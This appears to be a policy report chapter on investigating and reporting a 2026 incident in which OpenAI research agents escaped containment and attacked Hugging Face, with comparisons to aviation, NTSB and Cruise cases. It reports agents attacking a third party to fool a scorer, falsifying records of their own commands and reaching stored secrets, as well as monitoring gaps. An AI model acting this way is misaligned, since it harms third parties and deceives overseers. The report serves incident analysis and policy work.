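The technical report shows that OpenAI's own incident responders found the board on 27 June, eight days before the leaders who handled the July outage needed to know about it. In its summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that a team had seen the messages in late May but that those leaders did not know about the board or realise its significance, which makes it sound like a failure of communication between departments. A CAST analyst would want to see what the responders wrote down, who read it, and whether anybody had to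 look at it before approving the restart on 7 July.

No regulator had to approve the restart. JFrog, which makes the software behind the internal service, learned of one security flaw on 6 July. But OpenAI did not connect the outage to any danger for other companies.

This analysis suggests that more monitoring would not have been enough, because extra alerts would have gone to staff who had already judged one alert harmless. The method takes much longer than asking why five times, and it needs access to managers and their messages as well as to technical logs. There is also no good evidence on how many accidents it prevents. Studies that compare methods of analysis mostly count the causes each one finds, but finding more causes only helps if somebody acts on them.

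### Inquiry without blame

The on-call staff probably know better than anyone why the test continued, but they also have the most to lose by explaining it. *Blame-free* inquiry is meant to make it safe for them to explain. Investigators assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and the company promises not to punish them for honest mistakes they report. Many software companies already review outages this way. CAST also assumes that people acted sensibly, because an analyst who stops at "the engineer made a mistake" has not found out why a competent engineer made it.

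The promise usually doesn't cover recklessness or concealment. Managers may also try to use it to protect themselves. Sparing the engineer on duty shouldn't stop an inquiry from finding that executives ignored a warning. Two OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top executives months earlier, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*.

OpenAI's report names no individual employees, which fits the blame-free approach, but it also leaves out their reasons for what they did. The main purpose of not blaming people is to get them to give those reasons. The involvement of lawyers may partly explain the omission. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way because legal privilege can keep the experts' work out of court, but privilege can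 also keep that work from others who might learn from it.

### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. METR wrote its report with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. It was more than twice as long as OpenAI's but covered a much shorter period (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

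| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | April to late July | Formally 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7–13 July |
| Subject | The whole sequence of events, lessons for security and training, and planned changes | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Evidence | The company's own systems, staff and past model runs | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
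| Who set the scope | OpenAI | OpenAI chose the dates; both sides agreed on seven questions |
| Who controlled the text | OpenAI | METR, but OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information |
| Main omissions | The agents' instructions, the reasons for the decision on 27 June, and who approved the restart | Training, safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's response and its planned changes |

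The outsiders' access was unusually good in some ways. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a set that covered nearly every agent on the main message board. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data.

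Three people could not read anywhere near all the material, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These analysis agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR reports that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that they tended to side with the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

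The extra detail changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that went looking for the answers to the test. METR found that, within hours of starting to talk to each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check *how* they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. About 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's shorter summary also mentions the worry about the scorer. The difference affects what needs fixing, because hiding the answers better won't stop an agent that already has them and wants to conceal how it got them.

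OpenAI's control over the text weakens the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, but doesn't make it worthless. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". METR discloses the redaction terms and states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Still, it published findings unfavourable to OpenAI, including those about tampering, and listed its own limitations at length.

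The narrow scope did more harm than the redactions. The decisions people made on 27 June and 7 July are the least explained parts of the incident, and METR was not allowed to examine how OpenAI handled it. METR was also not allowed to examine the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents in that intrusion could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. Fortune cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, as saying that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

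On 25 September, researchers at a company called Parse published a third account, their own reconstruction, without any such agreement. The AI Incident Database summarises Parse's findings, which include nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created. OpenAI said this was consistent with activity it was already investigating, so its inquiry had evidently not ended with the August report.

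### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI had already tried one set of corrective actions, which failed within two days. On 5 and 6 July it closed the route that the agents had used, removed shared credentials and rebuilt the damaged service. This fixed a particular fault, but OpenAI had not asked why its agents kept looking for faults. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed soon after the rebuild, which could easily have looked like proof that the repair worked, but another attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July.

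The August plan is much broader. Its main promises are:

- **Security:** run risky tests in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and use AI models to search for weaknesses.
- **Monitoring:** read the reasoning of all models that have access to tools, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying.
- **Training:** set thresholds for stepping in when a model misbehaves, and test the behaviour of models that will never be released.
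- **Incident response:** define which warning signs staff must pass on, which teams must respond, and who can halt a test.

The most convincing change is that staff are expected to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the test could continue unless someone had a reason to stop it. CyberScoop describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's wording leaves it to staff, and the company was still building a system to end tests when nobody answers an alert.

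Much of the rest is unfinished. The plan lists several items under "changes made" that OpenAI "is developing", and it gives no completion dates or names of people responsible. A later investigator will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI did what it said it would.

OpenAI offers some evidence that the changes work. It reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring techniques while studying this incident, so they should do well on it. A fairer check would be to have outsiders stage a different kind of misbehaviour without warning and see who notices. OpenAI also found that models became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That result is relevant to ChatGPT customers, but it does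 not show that research tests are safe, because those run without the normal instructions.

The last step is sharing, and OpenAI did more of it than most companies would. It spoke at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, reported flaws to JFrog and published a long account of its own failures. Hugging Face published a more technical account that included lines of code. Other organisations could use the lessons, because by late August, according to LawAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents.

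### How the NTSB investigated Uber

The investigation of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 worked very differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which ran it, is an independent US agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* says its job is to determine the probable causes of accidents and recommend how to prevent similar ones. It can compel people to hand over evidence and testify, but it does not write or enforce safety rules. This separation lets it criticise the regulator more freely than an agency investigating its own decisions could.

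In the Uber case, the driver who was supposed to be supervising the car had been looking at a phone and glanced up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, but it also found that the software made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a crossing. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, had no safety manager in charge of assessing risk, and rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at its drivers. The board attributed the company's failures to supervise drivers and assess risks to a poor safety culture. It also found that Arizona had not overseen the testing properly.

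The NTSB made recommendations at each of these levels. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing risks before they test on public roads, and that the federal vehicle safety regulator require safety assessments from developers and evaluate them. By then, Uber had gone back to having two people in each car and had stopped switching off the car's built-in emergency braking during tests.

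If Uber had set the scope of the investigation, as OpenAI did, outsiders might have studied how the software behaved in the seconds before the crash and never asked about the unwatched recordings or the lack of a safety manager. But the NTSB can't force anyone to follow its advice, and the federal regulator kept the safety assessments voluntary in the years that followed.

NTSB staff also present the final report to the board at a public meeting, so that people can see who is doing the work and how (NTSB, 2026). US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies and witnesses less reason to withhold information.

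### Does AI have an investigator like this?

The United States has no such body for AI. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in September 2026 that no government agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate the OpenAI incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *Urgency Is Real* summarises their proposal. The agency could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. It could open a case only after a clear trigger, would have to limit its investigation to the incident in question, and would protect some confidential information.

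Others have asked for less. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy and safety researchers urged the Trump administration to investigate this one incident with help from independent auditors. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a procedure for investigating AI incidents in Utah, drafted by the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme.

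Meanwhile, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. They have real power, but their job is to find out whether a company broke the law. A company that may have to defend itself in court will be careful about what it volunteers, so their investigations are a poor substitute for an inquiry into causes.

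The case for a permanent investigator is stronger if serious failures will keep happening. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that they will, based on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. The recent run of containment failures is consistent with this theory, but a few months of incidents can't show that severe accidents are inevitable.

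A public investigator would face practical problems that the NTSB mostly doesn't. Minor AI failures are too common to investigate one by one, so much would depend on which failures trigger an investigation. METR's experience also suggests that the agency would need a lot of computing power and people who can interpret millions of lines of machine reasoning, and most of those people work for the companies it would be investigating. It would also have to work quickly, because an AI developer might replace a model several times in the roughly twenty months the NTSB took to finish its Uber investigation. The NTSB usually publishes early facts first, and in the Uber case it released a preliminary report after about two months.

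Arnold and Llerena note that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after a crash. Congress could impose a similar duty on AI developers before it settles the details of a new agency. The duty would cost relatively little, and an investigator who arrived months after a failure would still have evidence to examine.

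## Which failures must be reported to government, and who learns from the reports?

Investigators can only look into failures that somebody has noticed or reported. The public learned about the OpenAI incident because Hugging Face disclosed that it had been broken into and OpenAI then chose to announce that its agents were responsible. California has required frontier developers to report certain failures since January 2026, but a state official has said this incident did not qualify.

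### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents*, which they define in the same way. The laws differ mainly in how quickly the report is due and who receives it. The table is based on the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and California's reporting section as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack.

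The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the deadline in days.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
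| What counts | Four categories of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
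| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
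| What the public gets | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 | No regular publication |

In all three states, every frontier developer must report, including a start-up that trains a large enough model, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to do so.

The report can be very short. The states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but doesn't have to. Under the stricter EU code, developers send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

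Few people learn anything from a report filed with a state. Public records laws don't apply to it. Officials may pass it to other parts of government, though California and Illinois tell them to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security first. Other AI developers, who might have the same weakness in their own systems, have to wait for the yearly summary. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim.

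Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Hugging Face could have used the portal, but the state has to review only the reports that developers send.

### Did the OpenAI incident count?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the four categories of reportable incident, and three are easy to rule out.

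1. **Interference with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The incident injured nobody, so this category does not apply whatever happened to the weights.
2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.** The law's list of catastrophic risks does include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But the risk has to be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nothing on that scale happened.
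3. **Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **Deception by a model.** The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

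*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the injury condition in the third category to amendments made shortly before the bill passed. Without that condition, the July incident would very probably have counted.

Only the fourth category is open to dispute. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find each of its conditions uncertain. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which looks like deception, but they may simply have used every means available. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR has since partly answered that question by finding that agents falsified records of their own commands. It also concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. The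 case for deception is therefore stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote, or when Snow spoke, sixteen days before METR published.

Readers disagree about whether the evaluation condition excludes OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking skills on a set task, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer.

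Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of a mass disaster. On the other hand, agents that would break into one company unasked might also break into a hospital or a power grid. The law does not define how large an increase is "material", so Snow may well be right, but a developer that wanted to report the incident could have made a respectable case for doing so.

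A deeper problem is that a developer has to settle these questions before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) likewise describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law's reporting threshold serves that purpose badly because it leaves out the best-documented AI failure so far. Mission Local says the law also missed incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and one in May in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

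State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the Hugging Face attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 listed a model acting on its own, without a user's request, among its reportable incidents, and it did not require an injury. But it also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument under that bill.

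### What a deadline would have changed

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July. If the incident had been reportable and the deadlines had run from that day, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July and California's 15-day rule by 4 August. OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July, before either deadline, but did not give a detailed account until 26 August. Officials would not have learned anything sooner under a shorter deadline, and the short statement that the states ask for could have contained less than OpenAI's public post.

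The starting point matters more. OpenAI's staff had seen two serious warnings before the break-in, which began on 11 July.

| If the clock had started on | 72 hours | 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breaches) | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when an alert showed agents scanning the internal network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, after staff found that someone had administrator control | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
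| 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the deadline had run from either of the earlier starting points, a report under the 72-hour or 5-day rule would have arrived before the break-in. A report under the 15-day rule could have arrived during the attack or a week after it. But both warnings were near misses at most, and none of these laws clearly requires developers to report near misses. A state office would also have had to spot, within days and from a few sentences, a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed. Early reports are useful only if the agency has staff who can understand them and some way to make the developer respond.

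### Attempts to change the threshold

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems, because no third party was involved.

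The request may also have suited OpenAI commercially. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Darren Kimura, a chief executive in the industry, who points out that smaller competitors may struggle to afford such safeguards. That is a reason to look closely at the monitoring duty, which is expensive, but hardly one to reject a wider reporting duty, since filing a one-page report costs almost nothing.

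The legislature's session ended ten days after OpenAI's post, and the law did not change. At an October hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). In December she introduced AB 1. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those of the past year. Wiener supports amending the law. The bill cannot move forward before January.

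The explicit duty to disclose loss of control is a more important change than the lower threshold, which has attracted most of the attention. The lower threshold alone would not have made the Hugging Face attack a reportable harm, because the attack injured no one. It would help indirectly, because if a risk of one death counts as catastrophic, it is much easier to argue that an agent's deception has increased that risk.

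Arnold and Llerena would go further and make developers report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Such a broad requirement could overwhelm officials with reports. The Office of Emergency Services has already said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would require fast reports only for the worst cases and let developers send the rest periodically, in anonymised batches. They also want an agency to have the power to adjust the list, because events that are surprising now may be routine within a year.

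Congress could replace these rules. A House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The draft Great American AI Act defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the states in some respects and more narrowly in others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The proposed FRONTIER Act would displace the states' reporting rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that bill, warns that the ban on state rules would remain in force even if a court struck down the bill's transparency duties.

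### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has a separate system for near misses, which began in response to a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots about the approach, but nobody warned TWA's.

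The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

NASA's analysts read each report and sometimes phone the person who wrote it. They then remove identifying details and send back a slip that proves the person filed. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They publish a large share of the reports in a database that anyone can search.

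The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension when the pilot meets four conditions:

- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
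- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

This gives pilots a selfish reason to be honest. It also biases the record, because people file more readily when they think they may be in trouble. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't be used to work out how common a problem is. There is strong evidence that the reporting system finds hazards, but no good estimate of how many crashes it has prevented or lives it has saved, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

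An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system would have a harder time keeping reports anonymous. Thousands of crews might have strayed from their assigned altitude last month, but only a handful of companies could have lost control of a thousand agents, so people in the industry would recognize the developer even with its name removed. The AI reporting system might have to rely more on legal protection for the people who report, and it could publish the technical lesson without describing the incident.

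### What public databases can add

Without such a system, outsiders mostly rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and its editors group news reports about the same event under one entry. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in news from around the world. It covers far more articles with less human checking, and includes hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Both depend on the press, so a rise in entries may mean that AI is failing more often, or only that journalists are more interested.

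MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, has a scheme closer to NASA's. Organisations report AI security incidents in confidence, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with the participants. The scheme can capture incidents that never make the news, but only if companies volunteer them. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of the 13 AI companies in a Stanford group's study regularly carried out incident reporting.

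### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

A company can file a compulsory report on time and still leave out the worst part of what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet.

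Cruise met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to a later inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Staff played a video of the crash and relied on it to show the dragging instead of describing it, but the internet connection was poor. Cruise also left the dragging out of the crash report that federal rules required within a day, and out of a fuller report ten days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another government agency.

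The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The fines took much longer and came to about $2.1 million in total: $112,500 from the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million from the federal vehicle safety regulator, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cost and competition contributed to that decision, but losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

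The inquiry blamed the failure on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. This makes the case more relevant to AI developers, because a company can mislead regulators without planning to if its staff answer only the questions they are asked.

The state AI laws would make this kind of omission easier. They require a short statement, whereas the vehicle regulator required detailed forms, and they don't require a second report that could expose a gap in the first. They ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Frontier developers also don't need a permit, so no AI regulator can suspend one.

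### Candour and punishment

If a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, the company's lawyers will write it, and they will be tempted to decide that the incident did not qualify. But if reporting brings complete immunity, a reckless company can escape punishment by reporting its failures. Aviation regulators forgive honest mistakes that people report promptly, and leave crimes and accidents to investigators. The Cruise case is a good argument for also punishing concealment much more heavily than the failure itself.

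By this standard, the AI laws are oddly designed. They give developers no protection in return for a prompt and full report. In Illinois, reports go to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for a penalty under the law. New York's office has to consider passing reports to the state's attorney general. California comes closest to NASA's model because its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but does not bring the cases, though it too may forward the reports it receives.

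A better design would probably have two channels. Developers would report serious failures to a regulator under a simple test, such as whether a model gained access to a system without its developer's authorisation. They would send a brief notice within days and a full account later, and would have to correct any errors in either. They would report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot punish anyone. Prosecutors could not use those reports as evidence, though they could still build a case from other sources. The drawback is that the public would see less about individual companies, which is hard to defend while so much about these systems is unknown. Publishing the serious reports after a delay, with security details removed, would partly make up for this.

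Who reports also matters. Pilots report to NASA themselves, but under the AI laws reports are expected to come mainly from companies. Illinois law will protect safety staff who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The responders who saw the alert on 27 June had, as far as they knew, no evidence of either, so the Illinois law would have given them little protection if they had reported the alert.

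## Does leadership commitment make AI safer, and can a law require it?

A company's managers hear most warnings about its AI systems long before a regulator does, if the regulator hears them at all. The managers then have to choose between acting on a warning and keeping to the schedule. Leadership commitment means they will spend money, assign staff or accept delays for the sake of safety. Lawmakers can require some of the things that committed leaders do, though they can't order anyone to care about safety.

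### What commitment looks like

Almost every company says that safety comes first. Arrangements that cost something are better evidence:

- money, staff and computing power for safety work
- someone outside the product team who can stop a test or a release
- pay that does not depend only on shipping products
- an internal review board that examines risky plans and past failures
- auditors on the staff who report to the board of directors, not to the managers they check
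- a way for employees to object without risking their jobs.

Any of these can be ineffective. A bonus for having fewer incidents, for example, also rewards managers when incidents aren't reported to them. The power to stop things may be too narrow. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay a model's launch, but the research model that did most of the damage in July 2026 was never going to be launched.

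### Three lines inside one company

Banks and other large companies often divide this work using the *three lines model*. Operating teams manage the risks they create, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) applies the model to AI developers. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), divides responsibility in nearly the same way.

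| Line | Who this is at an AI developer | What they should ask about a risky test | The EU code's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating teams | Researchers, product teams and the executives in charge of them | How will we contain the model? | Ownership |
| Risk oversight | Risk and compliance staff, under an executive who runs no research or products | Is that containment good enough for this model? | Support and monitoring |
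| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Did anyone check, and could they have said no? | Assurance |

Schuett argues that the model exposes risks that every team assumes another team is handling. It also gives directors a source of information besides the executives they oversee. An internal auditor at OpenAI might have asked in the spring why nobody was monitoring the reasoning of agents in research tests. In a later article on internal audit, Schuett accepts that auditors slow work down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practice.

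Banks know this approach well, but it has not always prevented them from failing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank, whose job was to find such problems, ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

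### What other industries show

Psychologists measure *safety climate* by asking workers how much safety matters where they work, for instance whether a manager would stop a dangerous job that was running late. They then compare the answers with injury records. *Workplace Safety* (Christian and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of about 90 studies. It found a correlation of about −0.39 between a work group's shared climate and its accidents and injuries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Squaring the correlation shows that the two share about 15% of their variation. When researchers used each worker's own view instead of the group's, the correlation was about −0.14, or 2% of the variation.

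A correlation like this doesn't show that good leadership prevents injuries. A profitable company might have both considerate managers and new machinery, and the machinery might be what prevents most of the injuries. Injuries can also affect opinions of leadership, because workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt tend to think less of their managers. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) examined the two directions separately and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted later injuries. But workers' belief that management was committed to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries among the parts of safety climate.

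Experiments are more convincing because the researchers change something. Zohar (2002), in *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety*, gave some supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. The supervisors' own managers got the same figures and told the supervisors that safety was a priority. Unlike a comparison group, these supervisors began to discuss safety more often, and minor injuries fell in their teams. So pressure from above can change what supervisors do and make ordinary work safer. Whether such pressure prevents rare disasters is much harder to test.

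The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170, shows why the difference matters. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, surveyed and interviewed staff at all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its plants were safe. Managers had worked hard to prevent falls and car accidents but paid too little attention to the equipment that keeps flammable chemicals contained. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it trained its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and took the results as a sign that its research tests were secure.

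The Baker panel already knew about the explosion when it started its review, and it surveyed only BP's refineries, so its findings can't show whether BP was worse than its competitors. Some competitors may have had equally poor leadership but better luck. BP accepted the panel's recommendations, but in 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed fining the company $87 million, largely for hazards BP still hadn't fixed at Texas City.

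The US Navy has a more encouraging record. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then turned its commitment to safety into a rule by setting up SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documentary proof that the parts keeping water out of a submarine are sound. It has lost one submarine since, the USS Scorpion in 1968. SUBSAFE can't be the only reason for the improvement, because submarines also got better in other ways over those decades. But according to Kroll and colleagues, the Navy had cut safety work from the Scorpion's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner.

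### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no safeguards. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story in September, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of it.

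*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports OpenAI's reply to the Times. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Pusateri added that the company needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. The reported comments do not explain why the executives turned the two employees down.

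Complaints about security at OpenAI go back much further. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who say staff raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could read the details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and invests heavily in security. Fortune (2024) describes an earlier memo to the board from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who thought the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him and denied that the memo was the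 reason.

Hindsight makes all of these warnings look more telling than they may have seemed at the time. Executives at a large company hear many worries, and most are probably not followed by a disaster. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many warnings its leaders acted on, or how many turned out to be wrong. The complaints about access to code also have little to do with what happened in July. But hindsight can't easily explain why the two emails identified the same gap that OpenAI's own investigation later found, which was that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in research tests.

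Reuters reports that in August the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. Outsiders can measure this kind of commitment, but this one came a month after the attack.

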